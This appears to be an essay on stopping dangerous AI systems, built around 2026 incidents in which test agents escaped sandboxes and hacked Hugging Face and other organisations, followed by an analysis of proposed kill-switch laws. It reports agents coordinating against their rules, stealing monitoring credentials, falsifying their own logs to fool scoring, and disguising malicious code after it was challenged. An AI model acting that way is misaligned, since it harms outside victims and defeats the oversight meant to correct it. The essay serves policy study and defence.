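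A physical switch can still work on a dishonest system if operators can detect problems without relying on the system's own reports. They can use network records, electricity meters and complaints from victims, as long as the system can't alter them. Some shutdowns need no judgment at the time: a chip stops automatically when it loses a keep-alive signal, and a timer can interrupt a training run every night whether or not anyone suspects a problem. An operator can also keep a system off until someone has shown that it is safe to run.

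Outside evidence is much weaker when the harm looks like ordinary work. If a model quietly sabotages the safety research its developers assign it, the meters and network records will look normal. A nightly timer would interrupt the sabotage only until staff restarted the model in the morning.

Investigators also can't learn what the system did beforehand by cutting the power. Soares and colleagues wanted a correctable system to repair broken safety devices, or at least report them. An honest agent could tell investigators which passwords it had created and where it had sent files. In the Brown University scenario, only the agent could have supplied a complete list of its credentials.

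## What did the 2026 containment failures show?

In 2026, five organisations found that AI agents they were testing had acted against real companies or people. The best documented case is OpenAI's, in which agents taking a security evaluation got past their isolation and entered other companies' systems. Most of the damage was to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody has reported that these agents resisted being switched off, but for most of the time nobody tried to do so.

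Almost everything public about the human decisions comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Outsiders have checked only part of what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied what the agents did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Their study did not cover how OpenAI investigated the incident or what it planned to change. Two of them work for METR and one for the nonprofit Redwood Research, and they took no payment from OpenAI.

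### Eight weeks of warnings

| Date in 2026 | What people did | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw disallowed internet access | Isolation, and then passing on the warning |
| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to a security evaluation and let it continue | The decision to stop |
| 5–7 July | Responders repaired the flaws they had found, and evaluations resumed | Passing on warnings, and isolation again within about a day |
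| 8–18 July | OpenAI noticed nothing; Hugging Face ended the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July | Monitoring |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI received an alert, began stopping runs the same day and disclosed its role on 21 July | Speed, since the first stops took five and a half hours |

Isolation was the first safeguard to fail, and it failed repeatedly. The test environment was a sandbox with indirect connections to the outside, which is much weaker than an air gap. The July repairs closed the weaknesses that responders knew about, but the agents found others.

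The warnings also failed to reach the right people. The responders in June had noticed that agents meant to work separately were communicating with each other. When a worse problem forced OpenAI to open a security incident on 5 July, the leaders in charge did not know about the June finding. They treated the problem as a flaw in one internal service and restarted the evaluations two days later. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the breach.

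OpenAI's monitoring was patchy. The company had monitors that read its models' written reasoning during much of its training and most of its internal coding work, but it did not run them on these evaluations, so its alerts came from general security tools. Even after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it only as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged that the monitoring had plainly been inadequate.

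It is less clear whether anyone lacked the authority to stop the run. On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that it did not need to end, and OpenAI does not say whether they could have ended it themselves. OpenAI has since promised to specify who may pause or end an activity and who may approve a restart, so the rules were probably vague before.

OpenAI's safety framework did little to prevent the breach, and the kind of testing that frameworks require created the hazard. To find out how dangerous a model could be, OpenAI ran it without the protections that customers' versions have. Later experiments suggested that those protections could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise systems it should leave alone. Without them, the sandbox was almost the only safeguard. OpenAI's timeline does not mention its Safety Advisory Group or its foundation's safety committee, though both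 reviewed the response afterwards. Law did not help stop the agents either, and the subpoenas and bills came later.

### Was recognition the only thing missing?

One reading of these events is that OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time but failed to see that it should. Much of the record supports this, since staff could generally stop a system when they saw a reason to. The agents ran on machines that OpenAI controlled, and on 5 July its staff found a compromised service and took it offline the same day. OpenAI had also paused another unreleased model after it left its sandbox and posted to the software site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

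But "recognition" covers two different failures. Between 8 and 18 July, nobody at OpenAI who could act had the facts, and better monitoring would have helped. On 27 June, staff who could act had an alert, found the correct source and still judged that the run could continue. More alerts of the same kind might have led to the same decision. Staff needed a rule requiring them to stop the run when agents crossed a boundary, even if nothing bad had happened yet.

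The means of stopping runs were also less complete than this reading suggests. The alert on 19 July arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials to disable the monitoring. But when agents obtain credentials for the equipment monitoring them, a single intrusion can become a common-cause failure.

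Completing the shutdown took much longer. OpenAI blocked new runs of the evaluation on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the main model's family. It stopped the remaining training and inference related to that model on 25 July, then found another saved version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. With an up-to-date inventory of every copy, OpenAI would probably have finished several days sooner. It was still building a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company when it published its report.

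Stopping the runs did not undo what the agents had done. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain high-level access. OpenAI also had to rebuild the affected systems.

The attack on Hugging Face eased partly because the test limited how long agents could run. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack, but many of their runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator the researchers identified. Activity then fell sharply. Hugging Face's defenders deserve credit for ending the intrusion, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* relays a report that an open-weight Chinese model helped them. The defenders might have had a harder time against agents with no time limit.

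The reading is about right for 27 June, when ending one evaluation would probably have been enough. It fits July less well, because by then OpenAI had more to find, shut down and repair.

### Other developers and the UK institute

Developers already had some warning that sandboxes could fail. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from one in a test where it was instructed to try. The researcher in charge learned of the escape from an unexpected email, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026).

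After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own past evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, so the models did not have to escape.

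The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached a real company but continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether its target was real and wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

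Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it listed two alignment problems as well: the models had reasoned their way toward convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. It also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had attacked an outside company during a test. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, according to The News. According to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026), Irregular said the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped a sandbox. Competing developers that hire the same supplier can therefore fail for the same reason, even if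 the supplier is a specialist like Irregular.

Two days later, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta and asked, among other things, how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards. The question is useful for every developer, because companies have discussed who may stop a test much more than who may remove its protections.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Google knew of three similar intrusions by its model in July but disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google argued that they did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it detected that it was in a real company's systems.

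The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a different kind of incident in July, after deliberately giving agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

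AISI's mistake was to keep giving agents open internet access. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. No agent broke out of the sandbox, so a more secure sandbox would not have helped much. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and general security monitoring caught the activity on its fourth day.

| Case | From the start of the activity to recognition | From recognition to a stop |
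|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 days after agents regained internet access | 5.5 hours to the first stops, 10 days to the last |
| AISI | About 3 days | Within 1 hour |
| Anthropic | About 3 months for the earliest incident | Same day, though the runs that did the harm had already ended |

In all three cases, people took longer to recognize the failure than to stop it the first time. AISI responded quickly, but still days after the agents had begun contacting strangers, and a better off switch would have saved it less than an hour.

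### OpenAI's new procedure

OpenAI has changed both its containment measures and its rules for when to stop. It now bars high-risk test environments from reaching the internet, directly or through other services. Two separate layers of network controls enforce this, so a flaw in one should not be enough to let an agent out. OpenAI also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning.

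OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If staff meet both time limits, they will pause the activity within about an hour, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July.

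The rule's main advantage is that uncertainty now leads to a pause. On 27 June, staff apparently needed a reason to stop the evaluation, but under the rule they would need one to continue it. This suits evaluations well because pausing one causes little disruption.

But responders can mistake a real warning for a false alarm. The June responders knew that the suspicious activity came from an authorised evaluation, and a tired engineer could accept that as an innocent explanation. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that must trigger escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, which should make that mistake less likely. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings as false alarms when its monitors had correctly flagged flawed training environments.

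These agents can also do a lot in an hour. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the weekend of the attack, or roughly 350 an hour over two days. Anthropic now has an automatic filter that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. OpenAI also wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, and is working on a way to end evaluations when nobody answers a page. If staff can restart a test the next day, it seems clearly better to stop it before asking a person.

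OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim in hindsight, after tuning the monitors used in its investigation to this kind of behavior, and GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. A day's warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach without preventing it.

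Some of the best prevention is as simple as giving agents solvable tasks and clear instructions. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on such tasks were a major source of the trouble. AISI also found that faulty instructions had led some agents to believe that their task had no legitimate solution. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it, and to tell the model explicitly what is off limits. OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave its agents, as Forlini points out, so outsiders cannot judge how much difference clearer wording might have made.

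### An easy test for an off switch

The conditions were favorable for a shutdown. Every case arose in testing, on machines that the tester or its partner controlled, and nobody needed a court order or a foreign government's help to end a run. None involved a model resisting a full shutdown across many sites, so they are weak evidence about whether such a shutdown would work. They are also weak evidence about ordinary use, because the testers had removed protections that customers' versions normally have.

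The agents did show some of the skills that resistance would require. They researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two findings may refer to different records, but the designers of a shutdown plan that relies on logs need to know whether agents can alter those logs. In both accounts, the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automatic scoring, not the people supervising them.

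AISI's case was somewhat more worrying in this respect, because when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. When AISI published its report, it could not say how far the model believed it was acting in the real world, and its early evidence was mixed.

No one knows how many such incidents have occurred. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, faked results or otherwise acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic found its three incidents only because it searched for them, and Google disclosed its own only after a newspaper asked. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and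 their training data.

Even under these favorable conditions, the attack was not stopped on 13 July. OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know about the attack, and Hugging Face knew that it was under attack but not whose agents were responsible. An official with full power to order a shutdown that day would not have known which company to send the order to.

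## Who should have the legal power to order a shutdown?

Lawmakers could clear up some of that confusion in advance. A statute can name the official who may order a shutdown, the evidence that official needs and the companies that must obey. A more modest law could require companies to build a working switch but let them decide when to use it. No US law written for AI does either yet, although California's legislature passed a bill requiring a switch in 2024 and members of Congress proposed several shutdown laws in 2026.

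### California's change of course

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have barred developers from training a covered model until they could carry out a "full shutdown". The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and controlled.

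Developers also had to write down when they would use the switch, and to consider whether a sudden stop could disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters needed their own switch for any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model.

Under California's SB 1047, the company would have decided whether to shut down a model. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer and asked a judge for an order, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, although a small specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

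Newsom returned to the idea after the containment failures of 2026. In an executive order on 18 September, he told state agencies to speed up work on independent AI auditing and asked how dangerous models could be shut down. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names the four advisers, including AI governance scholar Gillian Hadfield and Stanford professor Rob Reich. It also lists two proposals under consideration: placing independent assessors inside frontier companies and requiring an emergency shutoff.

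The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and goes well beyond SB 1047. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

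Covering training and development is probably the most valuable part, because the known failures of 2026 happened before release or in tests. Requiring someone to verify the shutdown protocol is also a clear improvement on SB 1047, for the same reason that chemical plants test their valves.

The cap would be the hardest power to use. Anthropic and METR found it difficult to tell whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. A state official would have similar trouble deciding whether a model had designed its successor "without human input" if the model proposed every change and an engineer approved each one after a quick look.

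None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027. Congress could still block him. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models but also override state AI laws.

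### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The most detailed federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, offer it to others through an online service and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that build someone else's model into their own product can also qualify. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would update these definitions every year.

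Each covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not mention stopping training. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

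The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
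- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second requires any harm, so the power is much broader than the phrase "catastrophic harm" in the sponsors' announcement suggests. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100 million tasks a day and hide something from a monitor in one of every 10 million. The company would have ten covered incidents a day, and the secretary would nearly always have grounds for an order. The main limit on the power would then be the requirement that an order be proportionate to the incident.

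The power applies only after an incident has happened. It would not cover a model that could clearly help someone build a weapon but had not yet caused an incident.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The company reports a covered incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| The company carries out an order, preserves the weights and records, and notifies users | As soon as practicable |
| The company asks the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
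| The secretary answers; silence counts as a refusal | 5 days after the request |
| The company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order |

The order stays in force while the secretary reconsiders. Afterwards, officials must inspect the site or examine the company's records to check that it obeyed, and the secretary must report to Congress. The duty to preserve evidence is sensible, since investigators will need the weights and logs to find out what the system did. But 15 days is far too long to wait for the first report of an emergency, when California's limit for the most urgent cases is 24 hours.

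The secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, or up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The larger figure is about 11 percent of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a company of that size could afford to defy an order for weeks. The secretary would also have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before fining it. In an emergency, the attorney general's power to ask a federal court to enforce the order is probably a stronger threat than a fine.

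### Would it have stopped the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to two incidents, the Hugging Face breach and the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). But the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. The breach can therefore hardly have shaped the wording, though it may have given the bill publicity and urgency.

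The bill's shutdown power may not cover a breach like the one by OpenAI's agents. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured security test. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concludes that an identical incident would not trigger the power. A government lawyer could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the test stopped being controlled once the agents reached another company's servers. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that it was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. That question should be settled before an attack begins.

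The bill may also not cover models used only internally, such as the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the breach and Anthropic's Model 2. It applies to a company that makes "such technology" available to others and earns its revenue from it. OpenAI offers plenty of other models to the public, but if a court took "such technology" to mean the particular model, internal models would be outside the law.

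Even with better wording, the bill would not have helped on 13 July, because officials would not yet have known which company to order to shut down. By the time they could have addressed an order to OpenAI, the company had begun stopping the runs itself.

The June case was not a covered incident either. The government was worried about what Anthropic's models could do, and an ability alone does not qualify.

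There is a good reason to exempt testing: testers deliberately provoke models into hiding things and resisting shutdown, and companies would have a reason to test less if every time the testers succeeded counted as a legal incident. But the exemption could end as soon as a test affects a real person or an outside system. If the bill made that change and stated clearly that internal models count, it would cover most of the serious failures of 2026.

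### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September, he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that a single objection can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul feared that an open-ended rule would affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected this as another delay.

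Paul's concern about scope is reasonable, but a threshold can deal with most of it. Under the House bill's thresholds for computing power and revenue, a small company that makes prescription software would not need a switch. Its product could still stop working if it ran on a model that the government shut down.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, deals with the organisations where agents work. It aims to let businesses and federal agencies see and stop dangerous agents in their own networks, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). This ability is less dramatic than a government shutdown order, but Hugging Face needed it in July, and it works even when nobody knows who owns the agents.

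Senator Bernie Sanders would act much earlier, by banning superintelligent AI and systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. His proposal would also pause advanced development until a new federal regulator was running, according to his office. If the ban worked, fewer emergencies would require a shutdown. Officials would still have to judge which systems had the banned abilities, which is harder when a model can hide an ability during a test.

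| Proposal | Who would decide on a shutdown | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | The developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's November recommendations | The state, in an emergency | Legislation promised from January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security | Introduced in July, not enacted |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Fast-track attempt blocked in September |
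| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation whose network the agent is in | Introduced in September, not enacted |

Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill before the end of 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but that looks very unlikely. In mid-September, senators said that none of the Senate's AI bills was moving (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone. Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

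### What US officials can already do

Without a new law, officials have to use powers that Congress created for other purposes. The June order to Anthropic relied on export law, which would be much less useful against a model that only Americans used. Lieu's office called this use of export law "awkward".

Several large developers have also agreed to show US authorities new AI tools before release, but the German broadcaster DW notes that these agreements are voluntary and do not require a kill switch.

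Cutting the electricity is no easier legally than physically. Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could legally do it quickly. The best-known federal emergency power over electricity, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, lets the energy secretary order companies to connect facilities and to generate or deliver power. Congress wrote it to keep electricity flowing, and using it to cut off one customer would require a very broad reading of the law.

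A law that predates the internet gives the president a broader power to close communications facilities during a war or threat of war. A president might invoke it against a rogue AI, but network companies could challenge that, and it would be a very blunt way to stop one tenant in one building.

If private companies refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even before hearing from the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. But the government would still need a legal claim, a defendant and evidence that the defendant's machines were running the agent. In their scenario, the agent runs on leased servers, the logs are false and the data center owner is innocent, so assembling that evidence could take far longer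 than the hearing.

They also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system instead of how anyone would carry out the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act has this weakness. In the same scenario, the mid-sized firm running the agent would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it. The bill would cover the model's developer, but the developer could not reach the machines. The data center operator would have no duty to switch them off if it only rented out the space. SB 1047's rule for computing clusters was closer to the right idea, but it applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a frontier model.

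A better law would let the government send its order to whoever controls the relevant switch. It could also protect data center operators from customers' lawsuits when they obey in good faith, because an operator that fears being sued for cutting off the wrong customer has a strong reason to wait for a judge to rule.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has the most developed powers, but it designed them to remove unsafe products from the market. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that does not comply. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, which has a right to be heard. National authorities can make companies withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system within 15 working days, or sooner.

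These procedures protect companies reasonably well against arbitrary decisions. They suit a model that gives dangerous advice for months, but an agent could finish attacking hospitals long before the dialogue ended.

The Act's "stop" button is a design requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. The requirement has not taken effect yet, and it would often not cover a general-purpose coding agent. The Act also excludes most research and testing before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, and a recall would do little about a model that was never on sale.

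Britain has no comparable law for AI, and the government rejected an amendment on shutting down data centers. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would bring larger data centers under security regulation and let ministers direct regulated companies to deal with threats to national security. An AI agent breaking into computer systems might well count as such a threat, but a model causing harm in some other way might not.

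Under generative AI rules that took effect in 2023, China's regulators can already order a provider to suspend a public service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The country's Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary limits on network communications in a particular region during a major security incident, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. A company would have little chance of resisting these powers. But the generative AI rules do not apply to models that a developer keeps from the public, so they have much the same gap as the American bill and the European Act. California's recommendations avoid this gap because they cover training and development.

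### Company, official or judge?

Kennedy's approach is attractive because no politician can turn off a company's product. But it leaves the decision with the company, which pays for a halt and bears only part of the harm from continuing. Requiring a switch makes a halt possible and probably cheaper, but the company still has a reason to hesitate.

An official has different incentives from a developer. The public will blame an official who lets a dangerous system run if it causes a disaster, but the developer and its customers bear the losses when an official stops a harmless one. That could make officials too quick to order a shutdown, although a government that wants its AI companies to beat China's might be too slow.

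The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises the more obvious worry that the Trump administration would decide when to use the AI Kill Switch Act. The danger would exist under any president. If an official could have ordered Anthropic's models shut down for hiding something from a monitor, the company might have found it harder to refuse the Defense Department's terms in early 2026.

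The bill's safeguards against this are weak. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but doesn't need their agreement, and the president can dismiss all three. The secretary also decides the first appeal against the secretary's own order. The report to Congress has no deadline.

US aviation law offers a better model, and Lieu's drafters may have had it in mind. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounds an airline or pilot with an emergency order, the airline or pilot has 48 hours to challenge the claim that there is an emergency, and a ruling is due within five days. The AI bill sets the same two deadlines. But in aviation, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, makes the ruling and can suspend the order. Copying that feature would cause almost no delay, because the order would still take effect at once.

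The AI bill also sets no end date for an order. A company that repaired the fault after a month would have to persuade the secretary to lift the order while the 60 days for going to court were running out. If orders expired after, say, three days unless a judge extended them, officials could act immediately but would have to produce their evidence soon afterwards.

Under a rule that allows three days of legal argument, the system stays off while the lawyers argue. This answers some advocates of strong shutdown powers, who will say that even three days is too long in an emergency. A judge could still mistakenly allow a dangerous system to be turned back on, so the court should probably have access to independent technical advice.

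Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. Almost everyone in this debate also supports having a way to shut systems down, so the poll doesn't settle who should have the power to order it.

### What a mistaken order would cost

A wrongful order under the bill could last seven days before the secretary had to answer an appeal, if the company took its full 48 hours to file one. If the order stopped everything Anthropic sold, the company would lose about $1.3 billion in revenue in that time. An order against one model would cost much less. The bill provides no compensation, even for a wrongful order.

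Compensation for companies subject to shutdown orders would be worth adding, because it would give officials a financial reason to choose the narrowest order that works and give companies less reason to hide evidence that might prompt one. The government would have to avoid paying companies whose own carelessness made the order look necessary.

Customers could lose more than the developer, and the bill gives them fewer rights. The company must notify them, as far as practicable, once it receives the order, but only the company can appeal. A hospital in Manchester that relied on an American model would have no say if an official in Washington ordered it shut down. The secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, and the duty to keep an order proportionate should also discourage a sudden, total shutdown when a slower one would be enough. For a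 model that keeps misjudging insurance claims, for example, officials could give customers a day to move to an earlier version.

TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises companies' technology chiefs to consider shutdown powers in their contracts with AI suppliers now, before any law requires it. A contract can specify how much warning a customer gets and who pays for a replacement service, but the customer still has to arrange the replacement.

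The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent. That seems exaggerated for this bill, because the government would have no central switch. An official would send an order to each company, which would keep its own controls. But someone could forge an order, and a frightened employee might obey it. Companies would need a quick, reliable way to verify orders, perhaps by calling a known number and getting a second person's approval.

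### Models beyond the reach of an order

The United States can enforce a shutdown order against a foreign developer only through something the developer has in the country, such as an office, a bank account or rented servers. The AI Kill Switch Act lets the secretary investigate abroad where the law allows, but a Chinese company running a model in China could ignore the result. The Chinese government would have to cooperate, and it might suspect Washington of using a safety rule to damage a competitor. An agreement on emergency contacts and shared evidence would be more useful here than a larger fine.

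Openly published models are even harder to shut down. A developer that only publishes weights and runs no online service would probably not be a covered company. Businesses that host the model for others might be covered if they earn enough from it. The secretary could order those businesses to stop, but thousands of smaller users would keep their copies. Under the bill, the secretary must consider how developers release their weights when updating the definitions, but a new definition would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

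A shutdown power could even increase the number of such copies. A foreign bank or ministry that fears another cutoff like the one in June 2026 can download an open model and run it on its own computers, where no developer could switch it off either. More customers are likely to do this the more often governments use their power over hosted models and the less they explain their decisions.

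## Which instrument suits which danger, and which should come first?

Each instrument suits some dangers and does almost nothing about others. For example, a shutdown order can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and an air gap can't protect a service that anyone may log in to. The choice depends mainly on who controls the machines when the danger appears and whether people can still undo the harm by then.

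| Danger | What works best | What comes too late | What the remedy costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user misuses a hosted model | Filters and identity checks, then blocking the account | Blocking the account after the user has copied a dangerous answer | Refusals and delays for honest users |
| Agents leave a test environment | Isolation, live monitoring and a rule for stopping | New laws and subpoenas | Usually a short delay in testing |
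| Someone steals the weights | Security around the weights | Any switch the developer holds | Expensive sites and slower research |
| A developer publishes dangerous weights | A decision not to publish, or to wait | A recall or shutdown order | Less outside research and competition |
| A company knowingly passes its own threshold | An outside authority with inside information | Fines and lawsuits | Some mistaken halts, and sales lost to rivals |
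| Hospitals or utilities depend on a faulty model | A practised fallback, or a return to an earlier version | Looking for a substitute after the shutdown | Spare systems and regular staff training |

### While the developer still runs the model

A developer has the most control when a customer misuses a model on the developer's own service. It can filter requests, check who is asking and close an account within seconds. Closing an account can't take back an answer already given, so filtering matters far more against someone seeking weapons advice. But if an agent is carrying out a cyberattack through the service over several hours, closing the account can still prevent much of the damage.

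The burden of filtering falls mostly on honest customers. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks one innocent request in 1,000. It blocks 950 malicious requests and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about 1 in 106 blocked requests is malicious. Identity checks reduce that burden, but they also exclude people who can't prove who they are or whom they work for.

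Agents that leave a test environment usually start on machines the tester controls. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University describes a "self-exfiltration window", in which a highly capable system has begun to operate independently but does not yet have backup copies or other infrastructure. A local shutdown is most useful during this window. Isolating the system delays the window, and staff can use monitoring to detect when it has opened. Pausing one evaluation disrupts little work, so a company has little reason not to have a rule requiring it. A law can require such a rule beforehand but can't do much during an incident.

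### After the weights have left

If someone steals a model's weights, their copy will keep running even if the developer switches off every server it owns, and the developer's account checks and external filters will no longer apply. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists two safeguards that would stay with a stolen model: building it to run only on particular hardware, or making it impossible to retrain for new dangerous tasks. The researchers rate both as low in readiness, a grade for ideas without even a working prototype.

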